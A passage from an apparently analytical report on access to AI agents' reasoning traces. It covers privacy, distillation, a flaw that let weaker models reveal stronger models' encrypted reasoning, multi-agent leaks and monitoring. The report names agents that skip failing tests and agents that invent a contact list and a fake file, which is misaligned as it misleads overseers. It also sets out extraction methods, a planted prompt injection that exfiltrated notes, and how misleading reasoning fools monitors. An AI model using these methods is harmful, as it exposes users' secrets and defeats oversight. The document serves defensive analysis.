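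Distillation can also expose private data. Language models sometimes reproduce text from their training data, so if a competitor trained a student on the payroll agent's traces, the student might repeat the database password or an employee's salary to a stranger. The payroll company could not retrieve its data from a model it did not know existed. If it heard about the leak, it could change the password, but it could not make the salary private again.

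Javaheri and colleagues, citing Panfilov and colleagues, treat summaries as a useful protection against leaks of passwords and keys. That is probably true on the whole, since a shorter text has less room for incidental details. But the Gemini experiment shows that the protection is unreliable when the secret is central to the task. If the engineer had asked why the payroll program couldn't log in to the database, a summary might well have mentioned the password because it was the problem. Removing secrets works better than relying on the summarizing model to omit them.

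Privacy is a weak reason to hide a trace from the payroll company, which already holds the data, but it may be a good reason to hide parts of the trace from some of the company's employees. The engineer needs to know how the agent calculated a total, but not what a colleague earns. Companies usually control this with access rules for the database, but a trace can bypass those rules by copying a record into a log that every engineer can open. The company should restrict the log at least as tightly as the most sensitive data the agent could read.

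The company's employees never agreed to let an outside evaluator read their salaries. The evaluator can do most of its work with names, account numbers and passwords masked. Some investigations will need the unmasked text, for example to check whether an agent sent a particular person's record to a stranger. The customer could then release only the relevant passage.

### What an adversary can do with a plan

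An adversary who can read an agent's plan has time to prepare. If the payroll agent writes that it will next download a software library or read a certain web page, an attacker who sees this could try to tamper with it first. If the agent were searching for an intruder, its list of computers to inspect would show the intruder which machines to leave. A plan for routine work can also reveal business secrets, such as a new product or an office closure that staff have not yet been told about.

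A summary offers little protection here. It may leave out file names and figures, but it is meant to convey what the agent is doing, and the plan is usually the first thing to include. Some of Claude's progress updates include the next step. Masking secrets doesn't help much either, since an attacker may learn enough from "I'll check the backup server next" without any password.

Delay helps more, because most plans lose their value once the agent has carried them out. The user and the developer's monitor need the plan while they can still stop the agent. A regulator that wants to know how often agents misbehave can wait a week, and by then the intruder has been caught or has moved on. Outside researchers can usually wait even longer.

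Delaying a trace's release does not protect a plan that the agent will use again. If a payroll agent checks for fraud every month by examining payments above a certain amount, a dishonest employee who reads last month's trace can learn how to stay below the threshold this month. An auditor needs to read the same plan to judge whether the check is sound. The company should therefore give the auditor the full trace under a duty of confidence and keep it from the people whose payments the agent checks.

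## Whether hidden traces stay hidden

Rules about who may read a trace work only if the provider can enforce them. In the summer of 2026, three leading providers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could not. They had been sending customers encrypted copies of their models' reasoning, and someone who held such a copy could often get one of the same provider's weaker models to write it out in plain text. All three have since blocked this method, but some of the fixes inconvenience honest customers, and none can completely hide a trace from people who can talk to the model that wrote it.

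### What the encryption guarantees

With encrypted blocks, a provider doesn't have to store a model's reasoning between requests. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, mentions several cases where this matters, including customers with zero data retention, agents that call one tool after another, and applications that manage their own conversation history. A customer can pause a long job and resume it later, or move it to another model, without losing the reasoning.

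Panfilov and colleagues describe two guarantees that come with this arrangement. Confidentiality means that the customer can't read the block, and integrity means that the customer can't alter it to feed the model false thoughts.

The providers have not published their exact methods, but the blocks appear to use a standard technique called authenticated encryption. In this technique, the provider encrypts the trace with a secret key and calculates a tag from the encrypted text and some accompanying details, such as a version number. When the block comes back, the provider checks the tag and rejects the block if the tag doesn't match, which happens if anyone has changed even one character.

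Both guarantees concern what is inside a block. They don't limit who may send it back, in which conversation, or to which model.

### Blocks that worked for anyone

Matthew Green noticed the encrypted blocks in May 2026, when an agent he was setting up produced an error message about a signature. He found that altering a block always caused an error, but an unaltered block also worked in other conversations and under other customers' accounts. In one test, a GPT-5.5 session reasoned about a social security number. He put the block from that session into a new session on a different account, and the model mentioned the number unprompted.

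He concluded that each company was probably protecting every customer's reasoning with a single key that it rarely changed. This matters most to customers with zero data retention, since one key could open all of their blocks.

Matthew Green could not reliably extract secrets this way, because a model instructed not to reveal a fact usually withheld it even in another session. He reported his findings to OpenAI, which told him it couldn't reproduce them, and to Anthropic, which saw no security implications. He then published them, partly so that someone else could try.

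Panfilov and colleagues got a weaker model to write out the reasoning of a stronger model from the same provider. Providers had trained their strongest models to refuse such requests, but that training made no difference because the request went to the weaker model. In July 2026, they tested six models from each provider to see which could use another model's traces.

| Provider | What the models accepted | Exceptions |
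|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Traces from any other Claude model tested | Traces from Fable 5, which worked only in Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | In the three GPT-5.6 models, one another's traces and those of older models | The older models accepted neither newer traces nor one another's |
| Google | Traces from any other Gemini model tested | None |

The exception for Fable 5 suggests that Anthropic could already restrict blocks by model but did so only for its most capable one.

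The researchers had no original traces to compare with their results, so they relied on the providers' token counts. On 120 programming problems, most of the recovered traces were about as long as those counts implied. A summary would have been much shorter, so the weaker models were not just summarizing. But a paraphrase could be just as long as the original, so matching length does not prove that every word is right. Recovered details such as access keys are better evidence, because a model is very unlikely to guess them.

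The method was also cheap. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that recovering 10,000 traces would have cost about $720 at Anthropic's standard prices, not counting the cost of generating them, which an attacker who took blocks from public logs would have avoided. The provider would not have caught such an attacker by monitoring its strongest model for suspicious questions, because the attacker would have sent requests only to the weaker one.

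### What programmers published without knowing it

Many programmers share logs of their agents' work on GitHub and Hugging Face. Panfilov and colleagues recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials from 6,708 of these logged sessions. Some of the personal data belonged to fictional people in test scenarios, but real users' sessions contained 62 access keys for online services, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and seven private encryption keys. About one session in twenty leaked something sensitive.

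Of the 704 sensitive items in genuine sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. The model may have drawn some from its memory of earlier conversations, and programmers may have masked others before sharing the log.

Suppose the payroll engineer wants help with the rounding error and posts the agent's log on a public forum. The engineer finds the database password in the list of running processes and masks it. The trace repeats the password, but the engineer sees only a long string of random characters there. Until the providers fixed the flaw, a stranger could have recovered the password from that string.

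People could not redact a reasoning block they could not read, so their only safe choice was to delete the whole block. Panfilov and colleagues recommend removing every reasoning block before publishing any session in which an agent saw private information, but then nobody who downloads the session can continue it with the agent's earlier reasoning intact. If the payroll company had already posted the log, it would also have to change its password, because deleting the original would not remove copies.

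Providers could help without showing anyone the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers should at least disclose when a hidden trace contains personal information. A warning that a block contained a password would have been enough to stop the engineer from posting it, and a competitor could not train a model on the warning.

The same problem affects people who receive a block with a hidden prompt injection. In a second test of that attack, Panfilov and colleagues planted an instruction near the end of a published research session. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued the work, it sent its notes to the attacker's server after every change. The integrity check doesn't help, because the provider's own model wrote the planted text and the provider's key encrypted it.

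### The campaign against OpenAI in July 2026

While the researchers were testing the flaw, other people were already exploiting a similar one. On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning. The operators had moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and got it back as readable text. OpenAI stressed that the operators "did not break our encryption" or get into a database, which is accurate but not very reassuring, since they could still read the reasoning.

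Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first saw a little of this activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, about 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

OpenAI counted attempts, so these figures do not show how many traces the operators obtained. If five in eight requests on the two busiest days had worked, the operators would have had 10,000 traces, as many examples as Zhang and colleagues used in their distillation experiments.

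Matthew Green had reported to OpenAI by May that its blocks worked across accounts and models, so the underlying weakness was not new. The operators' advance was to turn it into a dependable way of getting the text, a method OpenAI called novel. OpenAI fixed the bug, banned accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring. It also said other companies' models had the same vulnerability.

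#### Who was behind it

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. It was not sure whether all the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

OpenAI's secrecy about how it linked the accounts is understandable, since the details would help the next group avoid detection. Outsiders can still reasonably accept that someone ran a large extraction campaign, because Panfilov and colleagues independently showed that the method worked. But they have to rely on the judgement of OpenAI, which competes with Moonshot, about who ran it.

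An experiment by Panfilov and colleagues provides some indirect evidence about Moonshot's models, though not about this campaign. They started Kimi K3's reasoning on 30 difficult questions with the first 1% of the reasoning recovered from Claude Opus 4.8, then let Kimi write the rest of its reasoning and its answer. On the 15 science and mathematics questions, the overlap in wording between Kimi's answers and Claude's rose from 0.160 to 0.305, where the maximum is 1. On the other 15, it rose from 0.203 to 0.289. Inkling, another open model, hardly changed under the same treatment.

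One explanation is that Kimi K3 had learned from Claude's reasoning, but the researchers say their results cannot establish this because they used a small set of questions and imperfect copies of the traces. The effect may also have come from answers or from text on the public web. The paper introducing Kimi K3 dates from July, so the model can hardly have learned much from a campaign that peaked late that month.

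### OpenAI's defences and what its tests show

OpenAI described its improved defences on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trains the model to recognize and refuse attempts to obtain its reasoning while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Separate classifiers check what users send and what the model returns. The output check also covers the instructions an agent sends to its tools, because the agent could copy its reasoning into them.

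With GPT-6.2, OpenAI also began tying each encrypted block of reasoning to the history of the conversation it came from, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read newer models' traces.

OpenAI tested these defences by having six AI models attack its own models and adapt their approach to the replies. The attackers had only the information available to an outside user. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) gives the same average success rates as the Japanese report.

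| What the attack tried to obtain | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra with the new defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning behind the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Both the model and the defences changed between the two columns, so the figures do not show how much each contributed. They are also averages, whereas a real attacker would use whatever worked best. Still, a drop from more than half to one in 500 is too large to dismiss. The 54.0% is also striking because GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after OpenAI had stopped the July campaign.

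A competitor that wanted 10,000 traces would have needed roughly 18,500 attempts at the old success rate of 54.0%. Its better option now would be to target the reasoning behind the current request, which would take roughly 1.1 million attempts at a 0.9% success rate. A well-funded competitor could make that many, since the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February involved 16 million exchanges. But it would struggle to keep its accounts, because OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, as webindia123 reports, and shares signs of attack with other providers.

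A thief who wants one password cares less about the success rate than about whose block it is. The thief has to get the payroll company's block and then find a model that will accept it. Tying blocks to their original conversation makes this much harder, even for someone willing to try thousands of times.

日本時事新聞 also gives scores from OpenAI's comparison of student models. On a test of hacking skills, the student trained on full traces scored 36.0% and the one trained on summaries scored 26.2%, but the order reversed when the students could reason only briefly.

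Anthropic announced its own measures on 12 October, including a two-stage classifier. The same Japanese report says these measures cut the amount of reasoning people extract through Anthropic's own platform to between a tenth and less than a hundredth of its previous level. Anthropic estimates that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. A company that sends 10,000 requests a day might therefore lose up to ten, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests. OpenAI's document doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

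There is also some independent evidence that the original flaw is gone. Panfilov and colleagues could no longer carry out the same attacks after they reported the flaw to the providers. This result does not cover attacks they did not try.

### What each repair costs

Panfilov and colleagues propose a range of fixes, and the providers have adopted versions of several. Most of the fixes remove some of the flexibility that attracted customers to encrypted blocks.

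| Repair | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep traces on the provider's servers | Theft of a block from the customer's files | More storage and complexity, and a conflict with zero data retention |
| Tie each block to one account | A stranger using a leaked block | Colleagues with separate accounts cannot resume each other's work |
| Tie each block to one conversation | Moving a block to a conversation set up to reveal it | Editing, shortening or branching a conversation may lose the reasoning |
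| Tie each block to one model | A weaker model revealing a stronger one's trace | The reasoning is lost when a customer switches models |
| Retire old encryption keys | Anyone decoding blocks that are already public | Customers cannot resume old sessions with their reasoning |
| Delete reasoning after each turn | Any later theft | Weaker performance on long tasks, and no trace for investigators |

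Tying a block to an account is probably the best compromise. The provider includes the account's identifier when it calculates the tag. When a block comes back, the provider rejects it if that identifier doesn't match the account making the request. The provider doesn't need to store anything. If the payroll company accidentally published a log, a stranger couldn't use the blocks without access to the company's account. Companies whose engineers share sessions would need linked accounts, which Anthropic already allows on some models.

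#### Tying a block to its conversation

An attacker can use a block from their own account, so the provider also has to check where in a conversation the block belongs. Panfilov and colleagues suggest a chain of hashes. Each block would carry a value calculated from the block before it:

value for block n + 1 = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(block n ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

H is the hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data, and the salts are extra values mixed into the calculation. If someone moved the payroll agent's thirtieth block to a new conversation, the block before it would be different or missing, so the value would not match and the provider would refuse to decrypt the block.

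Customers have good reasons to change a conversation. Long sessions fill up with old test results, so agent software often shortens them. Under the strictest rule, every block must directly follow the one that originally came before it, so removing one would invalidate all the later ones. Panfilov and colleagues prefer a looser rule that checks only whether the surviving blocks are in the right order. The provider would keep one hash covering the whole session and use it to verify the remaining blocks. This would require a little storage, but the provider couldn't read any text from the hash.

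The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who returns an entire conversation in its original order will still pass the chain's check. But the attacker needs the complete session instead of a single block, so large-scale extraction takes more resources.

They also propose that a provider never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break ordinary use, because a customer sends the earlier blocks back with every new request. The provider would need to keep some record of each session to tell these normal returns from suspicious ones.

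OpenAI's rule can hurt honest customers. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI can discard later reasoning when a developer replaces old messages with a summary, cuts down a tool's output or changes the settings partway through. The model then has to think again, which takes more time and money and may produce a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to add only to the end of a conversation and to use its own tool when they need to shorten one.

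The payroll company's software might detect the password in the list of running processes and remove it from the conversation before the next request. That is a sensible precaution, but it changes an earlier message, so the agent could lose the reasoning that followed. The company would do better to filter the list before it reaches the agent. If the filter misses the password, the company has to choose between leaving it in the conversation and paying for the agent to work through the problem again.

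#### Switching between models

Tying every block of reasoning to the model that produced it would stop weaker models from exposing the reasoning of stronger ones. But many customers use an expensive model to plan a task and a cheaper one for routine steps, and the cheaper model would have to start without the planner's reasoning. OpenAI's approach is a sensible compromise because it keeps newer traces away from poorly protected older models while still allowing some switches between models.

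Of these repairs, only retiring old keys protects blocks already on the internet. Panfilov and colleagues suggest a transition period in which customers can prove that they own old sessions and have them re-encrypted. This period should be short, because the old blocks would stay vulnerable throughout it if the provider still accepted them from anyone.

### Getting the reasoning without a block

Panfilov and colleagues see a more fundamental problem that would remain even if encrypted blocks were handled perfectly. A model has to read its earlier reasoning in order to use it, so a customer who can't read the encrypted text can still ask the model about it. For this reason, they call encrypted reasoning at best "semi-hidden" and warn against treating the blocks as a safe place for secrets.

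In a June 2026 study, Lu and colleagues tested whether prompts alone, without an encrypted block, could get a model to put its reasoning in the visible answer. They used openly available Qwen3 models so they could compare the visible text with the actual trace. The models had instructions not to reveal their reasoning.

With the most effective prompts, the overlap between the visible reasoning and the trace was 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 when the researchers just asked the model to repeat its reasoning. The visible reasoning was far from an exact copy, but a student model trained on it got 96.7% of the score of a student trained on real traces, averaged over several tests of mathematics and programming.

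An overseer should be more cautious with such text than a competitor, who only needs reasoning that teaches a student model well. The prompts also changed how the model reasoned, so its trace was less like its normal one than after a simple request, and its answers matched its normal answers slightly less often. An investigator needs to know what the agent was thinking when it skipped the test, and a trace produced later under unusual prompts is poor evidence of that.

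Lu and colleagues did not test commercial models, because the providers' terms restrict this kind of extraction. Those models have special training and classifiers that the Qwen3 models lacked, so they should resist it better. The closest published figure is OpenAI's 0.9% for reasoning behind the current request, but it comes from the company's own test.

Some information can leak even if nobody recovers a word of the trace. Matthew Green showed that the size of an encrypted block, the number of reasoning tokens and a model's response time can all reveal how much it reasoned. If the model reasons longer when a hidden fact is true, an observer may be able to tell whether the fact is true. Green used this to recover a short secret he had put in an application's private instructions, even though the model never disclosed it in an answer.

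Better encryption cannot fix this, because even if a provider padded every block to the same size, the customer would still see the delay and would need the token count to check the bill. Matthew Green suggests a model might have to decide whether a request is acceptable before reasoning about it, but points out that the decision often requires reasoning too. The attack is slow and reveals very little at a time, so it threatens a short password much more than a 20,000-token trace.

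### What outsiders lost when the flaw was fixed

The flaw also let outsiders check what providers were hiding. Panfilov and colleagues used it to compare summaries with the reasoning behind them. Nobody outside the companies can repeat that comparison on current models in the same way.

The rules have also become stricter. OpenAI's new usage policy, in force since 20 November, bans customers from trying to extract protected reasoning, and 日本時事新聞 says the ban applies even if they don't train a model on it. The payroll company would apparently break the rules if it tried to recover its own agent's trace to find out about the skipped test.

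O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for these tokens and need to read them to notice when an agent is going wrong. The November changes didn't remove any raw text that OpenAI had been willing to show, so this is an objection to hiding traces at all. But the objection is stronger now that customers have no other way to see them. A provider that makes its traces harder to steal has less reason to refuse supervised access, because it can let an auditor or a deployer read a trace without worrying that thousands of strangers are collecting the same material.

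Panfilov and colleagues think that, considering safety alone, it would be better to let users read unredacted reasoning, because many more people could then look for signs of trouble. They suggest that providers consider dropping the encryption for older models, which would have a fairly small commercial cost once open-weight models had caught up. Providers would still have to filter dangerous details and keep each customer's traces from other customers. They should also make only new traces from the older models readable, because the old encrypted blocks that programmers have posted online still contain the programmers' passwords.

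## What other agents should be able to see

People usually read a trace to find out what an agent has done, but another agent more often needs to know what it will do next, so that the two don't get in each other's way. How much the other agent should see depends on its relation to the first. It may belong to the same company, work for a supplier seeking a higher price, or have the job of checking the first agent's work.

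Encryption can keep a deployer from receiving an agent's raw reasoning trace and passing it on to other agents. But agents also exchange plans, messages and notes, and the deployer of an open-weight model can share everything, including the trace.

### Agents on one team

Suppose the payroll company asks one coding agent to fix the rounding error and another to add weekly pay periods. Both have to change the function that splits a month between two jobs. Each agent's own tests could pass, and the combined code could still be wrong.

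*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of tasks like this. In the hardest pairs, the two requests called for conflicting changes to the same code, but one carefully written version could satisfy both. The table shows how often the final code satisfied both requests. The last column averages six combinations of model and agent software on a larger set of tasks.

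| Who knew what | Claude Opus 4.8 | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| One agent had both requests | 62% | 60% |
| Two agents, each unaware of the other | 16% | 19% |
| Two agents, each told that the other existed | 26% | 19% |
| Two agents that could also send messages | 20% | 24% |
| Two agents with messages and each other's request | 56% | 48% |
| Two agents working one after the other | 54% | 60% |

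A message channel alone improved results only slightly. Results improved much more when each agent also received the other's request word for word and was told to solve both together. Having the agents take turns worked about as well and used far fewer resources, but a company with 100 agents can't have each one wait for the other 99.

These agents lacked a statement of each other's goals, which would take only a few lines. Seeing more of another agent's work sometimes did harm. When agents working in turn could also read the history of earlier edits, the share of handovers in which one overwrote the other's work rose from 15% to 30%. They often treated the earlier edits as failed attempts at their own task.

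The experiment did not test sharing raw traces, which might help with other kinds of work. *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026) notes that models can choose better answers after exchanging reasoning traces, but warns that the exchange may also make them less reliable.

Coding agents may need to share only a short plan. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that each agent declare, before it starts, which parts of the code it will touch, so that a scheduler can keep overlapping jobs apart. A warning during the work often comes too late, because the other agent has already written the conflicting code.

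Serious clashes may also be rarer than these tests suggest. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) built tasks in which parallel changes clashed in 97% of runs. A message describing the other agent's finished change rescued 82% of runs. But they found one clash in 834 runs based on pairs of real changes that people had reviewed and accepted.

#### Secrets in messages between agents

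Sharing information between agents can expose private details even inside one company. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business, with one agent delegating work to another. It counted a leak whenever a sensitive detail appeared where the task did not require it. Messages between the agents leaked in 68.8% of runs, and final outputs in 27.2%. In 41.7% of all runs, the output was clean but the agents' messages or shared memory contained a leak, so an auditor who read only outputs would have missed it. In one healthcare system, a scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation after sending another agent the patient's complete medical record.

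The models date from the GPT-4o generation, so current ones may do better. The standard is also strict, because it counts messages that never leave the company. Still, every agent that receives a secret can repeat it in another log.

Sharing raw traces would probably spread even more secrets. In a smaller test, El Yagoubi and colleagues found secrets in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's logged reasoning in 85% of scenarios, and in what it sent to outside tools in 74%. The reasoning included some details that the model then left out of what it sent.

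As a team of agents grows, information can reach agents that nobody had in mind when sharing it. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) measured how often protected details reached agents that were present only because the team had grown. The rate was zero in a team of two, which has no such agents, and rose to 52.2% in more complex teams.

They also compared two ways of filtering messages. Blanket redaction, which removes every sensitive detail it detects, let through 28.3% of the improper disclosures and only 20.5% of the permitted ones. A filter that also checked whether the recipient was entitled to each detail let through 29.25% of the improper disclosures and 94.1% of the permitted ones. Most of the second filter's failures came from not detecting a secret. The payroll company would therefore do better to keep the database password away from the second coding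 agent than to rely on a filter to catch it.

#### Instructions and mistakes that spread

A message can also change what the next agent does. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) describes research in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others. Sharing a whole trace is riskier than sharing a result, because the trace may include an action the first agent was about to take. If an attacker's bug report had persuaded the first payroll agent to send the export to an outside address, the second might carry out that plan. Agents that work together have to make requests of each other, so blocking everything that looks like an instruction is not a good answer. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work which found that defences against the spread of instructions between agents can also impair collaboration.

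Honest mistakes spread in the same way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes four agents organizing an event in a public experiment. One invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a name that suggested the list existed, and the others took the file as proof. The agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

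Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing freely to each other. The payroll company's coding agents could exchange the task, the files each will edit, any functions whose behaviour will change, and the tests that have run. Another field could mark which statements the agent has checked. These fields leave little room for a password or a stray instruction, and software can reject a form with a missing entry. An agent that needs more can ask a specific question.

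### Agents with different owners

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents cooperate without seeing each other's internal workings. One agent sends a request, and the other does the work and returns updates or a result. According to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, neither has to reveal its memory, its proprietary logic or how its tools work. Salesforce's *agent2agent protocol* explains that the rules cover how agents communicate, "not how they think".

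A price negotiation shows why a company would want this. Suppose the payroll company's purchasing agent is negotiating for a year's access to a supplier's tax data. It will pay at most $50,000, its reservation price, and the supplier's agent will accept $38,000 or more. Any price in between leaves both companies better off, and they have $12,000 of gains to divide.

| What the agents know | Possible price | Payroll company's gain | Supplier's gain |
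|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own limit | $44,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| The supplier's agent has read the buyer's limit | $49,900 | $100 | $11,900 |
| The buyer's agent has read the supplier's limit | $38,100 | $11,900 | $100 |

The middle price in the first row is only one plausible outcome. In the other rows, the better-informed agent makes a final offer just inside the other agent's limit, and that agent accepts because a small gain is better than none. A supplier that read one sentence in the buyer's trace, such as "I can go up to 50,000 but will open at 40,000", could take almost the whole gain.

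The buyer could protect itself by refusing unfair offers, but it would then lose some deals worth making. It could also have its agent write a false limit in the trace to mislead the supplier, but then the buyer's own overseers would no longer know which limit the agent was using. Showing traces to a bargaining opponent therefore creates another reason to make them misleading.

A2A doesn't stop an agent from giving away its limit in an ordinary message. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite a benchmark called MAGPIE, in which agents leaked private information in up to 56% of cases during negotiation, despite explicit instructions not to. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that even a hint about low stock or a deadline can weaken a buyer's position. The agent needs such facts to negotiate well, so the paper proposes checking each outgoing message instead of withholding the facts from the agent.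 In the bargaining experiment in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), each agent writes its public message and its private reasons in separate fields, which makes it clear what a filter must keep private.

#### Agents that need to cooperate

Agents with different owners may still have to share some information. In *CalBench* (2026), Zou, Yao and colleagues had AI assistants with private calendars arrange meetings for different people. If an assistant doesn't say how inconvenient a change would be, the others may not have the information they need to divide the inconvenience fairly. But they don't need to know that the appointment it would have to move is with a doctor.

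Assistants that revealed more did not reliably produce better schedules. When some appointments were harder to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick each arranged about 77% of their meetings. Llama revealed less about its calendar (a leakage score of 3.49 against 4.60) and caused less avoidable disruption (0.24 against 1.49). Llama took part in fewer games, so the exact gap may not hold, but the result does show that an assistant can share a few useful facts and keep the rest private.

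### What readable programs can do that traces cannot

Game theory offers an argument for more openness. Suppose two payroll companies' agents use the same government tax server, which slows down if they flood it with requests. If both agents limit their requests, each company gains 3. If both flood the server, each gains 1. If only one does, its company gains 4 and the other gains nothing. A company gains more if its agent floods the server, whatever the other agent does, so two agents that interact only once and can't read each other's reasoning or plans will both flood it, and each company will gain 1.

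In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. Suppose both companies submit this rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, flood." Both programs hold back, and each company gains 3. If one company switched to any other program, the other company's program would flood, and the company that switched could gain at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz proved more generally that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent.

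Requiring identical programs is fragile, since one extra space would end the cooperation. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) later replaced the text comparison with a search for a proof that the other program will cooperate.

A trace is much weaker evidence than a program. The program a player reads is the one that makes the choice, whereas a model can write that it will hold back and then flood the server. A program also fixes what will happen against every possible opponent, while a trace records a model's reasoning on one occasion, and the same model might reason differently if asked again. Finally, Tennenholtz's programs run on a shared machine, so nobody can show one program and run another, but a company could invent a trace or edit an unflattering one before sending it.

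Giving the other side the model and its instructions would come closer, because it could then run the model and see how it behaves. But that would hand over the developer's product and the deployer's secrets, and a large model is too complicated for anyone to prove what it will do in every case.

A better option for agents that can write code is to each submit a short program that makes the decision, and keep the reasoning behind it private. The tax server's operator could run both companies' rules for sending requests. For the data contract, a program in a sealed area of a processor could take both reservation prices and announce a deal at the midpoint if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. Each side would still have some reason to misstate its limit, so a few worthwhile deals would fail. After a deal, each could also work out what the other had submitted, which would matter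 when they renewed the contract.

### Agents that check one another

An agent that checks another agent's work is a monitor, so it has to see much more than a colleague or trading partner does. If the payroll company had a second agent review the first one's session, the reviewer would need to see the remark about the rounding test as well as the changed code.

The reasoning may persuade the reviewer, as it did the AI monitor in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, *Science News*, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) found that a monitor missed most of these cases once the reasoning sounded well meant, even though the agent's actions had not changed. The actions alone revealed about three-quarters of the misbehaviour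 in the tests, so the monitor's overall score hid much of the weakness. Of the defences tried, only information from outside the trace helped much.

A reviewer should therefore have its own evidence. At the payroll company, it could run the skipped test and compare the exported totals with a few payslips. Like any monitor, it should also judge the work before it reads the reasoning.

The trace may also contain a prompt injection. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that overseers should treat an agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and should protect the systems that record and display them because those systems are critical to security. A reviewer that reads untrusted text should not be able to change the code or send messages outside the company. It could run the tests in a closed environment and return a verdict with the supporting passages.

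Adding reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss one case in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes were unrelated. But Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Reid and colleagues recommend using different models and hiding each agent's answer from the others until all have answered.

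The agent under review should not be able to read the reviewer's reasoning. That reasoning would show which signs the reviewer looks for, which could help a misbehaving agent avoid detection. The agent usually needs only enough feedback to correct its work, such as "restore the rounding test and fix the failure".

### Reasoning spread over many agents

People must still be able to find out what a group of agents did. Reid and colleagues warn that when several agents plan and decide together, "no single log captures the full reasoning chain in one place". One payroll agent might find the failing test, a second decide it is unimportant, and a third add the skip marker. Each trace could look reasonable, and a person who read only the third trace would see an agent following an instruction.

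The framework recommends recording the whole chain of actions and messages, with a lasting identity for each agent, and logging what each agent inferred from what it received. The logged inferences would show whether "unimportant" came from the first agent or the second. Overseers would then have a complete record, even though no single agent did. To test whether overseers can use the record, the company could ask reviewers to reconstruct a finished job from it and measure how long they take and what they miss.

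One company can assemble such a record because it controls all the agents. When the payroll company's purchasing agent deals with a supplier's agent, each company has only its own agent's records. If the two agents agree on terms that neither company wanted, each company will need the other's records to find out why, and each will have a commercial reason to withhold its own. Their contract could require both to keep their logs, mark every message with a shared reference number, and let a neutral investigator read both sets of logs together.

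## A tiered access scheme worked through for one company

Suppose the payroll company has grown. Its engineers leave coding agents running all day, and payroll clerks at its clients use another agent to correct export settings and explain payslips. Together the agents run 10,000 sessions a day, and the company needs written rules on who may read the traces.

The scheme below assumes that the company can get raw traces, either by running an open-weight model such as gpt-oss or under a contract with the model's developer. Without raw traces, the developer would have to run the monitor, and the company could apply the remaining rules only to summaries.

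In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published guidance (CISA, 2026) that tells operators to monitor an AI agent's internal reasoning as well as its prompts, tool calls and actions, according to TechInformed. Software can do nearly all of this monitoring.

### Who reads what

| Reader | What they see | When | For how long | Who approves |
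|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated monitor | The agent's actions, then the raw trace | While the agent works | It keeps its flags for a year, but no text | Head of security, who renews the permission every quarter |
| Security reviewer | The flagged passage, then more of the redacted trace if necessary | Within a day of a flag | One hour per opening | Automatic for an assigned flag; two people for anything else |
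| Engineer | The plan, a summary, and the redacted trace of the engineer's own sessions | During and after the session | 7 days, or 45 if the session changed payroll code | Team lead, once |
| End user (a client's clerk) | The plan, a short summary and the answer | During the session | As long as the client keeps the conversation | Nobody each time; the company decides what the summary may contain |
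| Outside evaluator | A random sample of redacted traces, on the company's equipment | At least a week after the sessions | Until the review ends | Head of security and the compliance officer, within the terms of clients' contracts |
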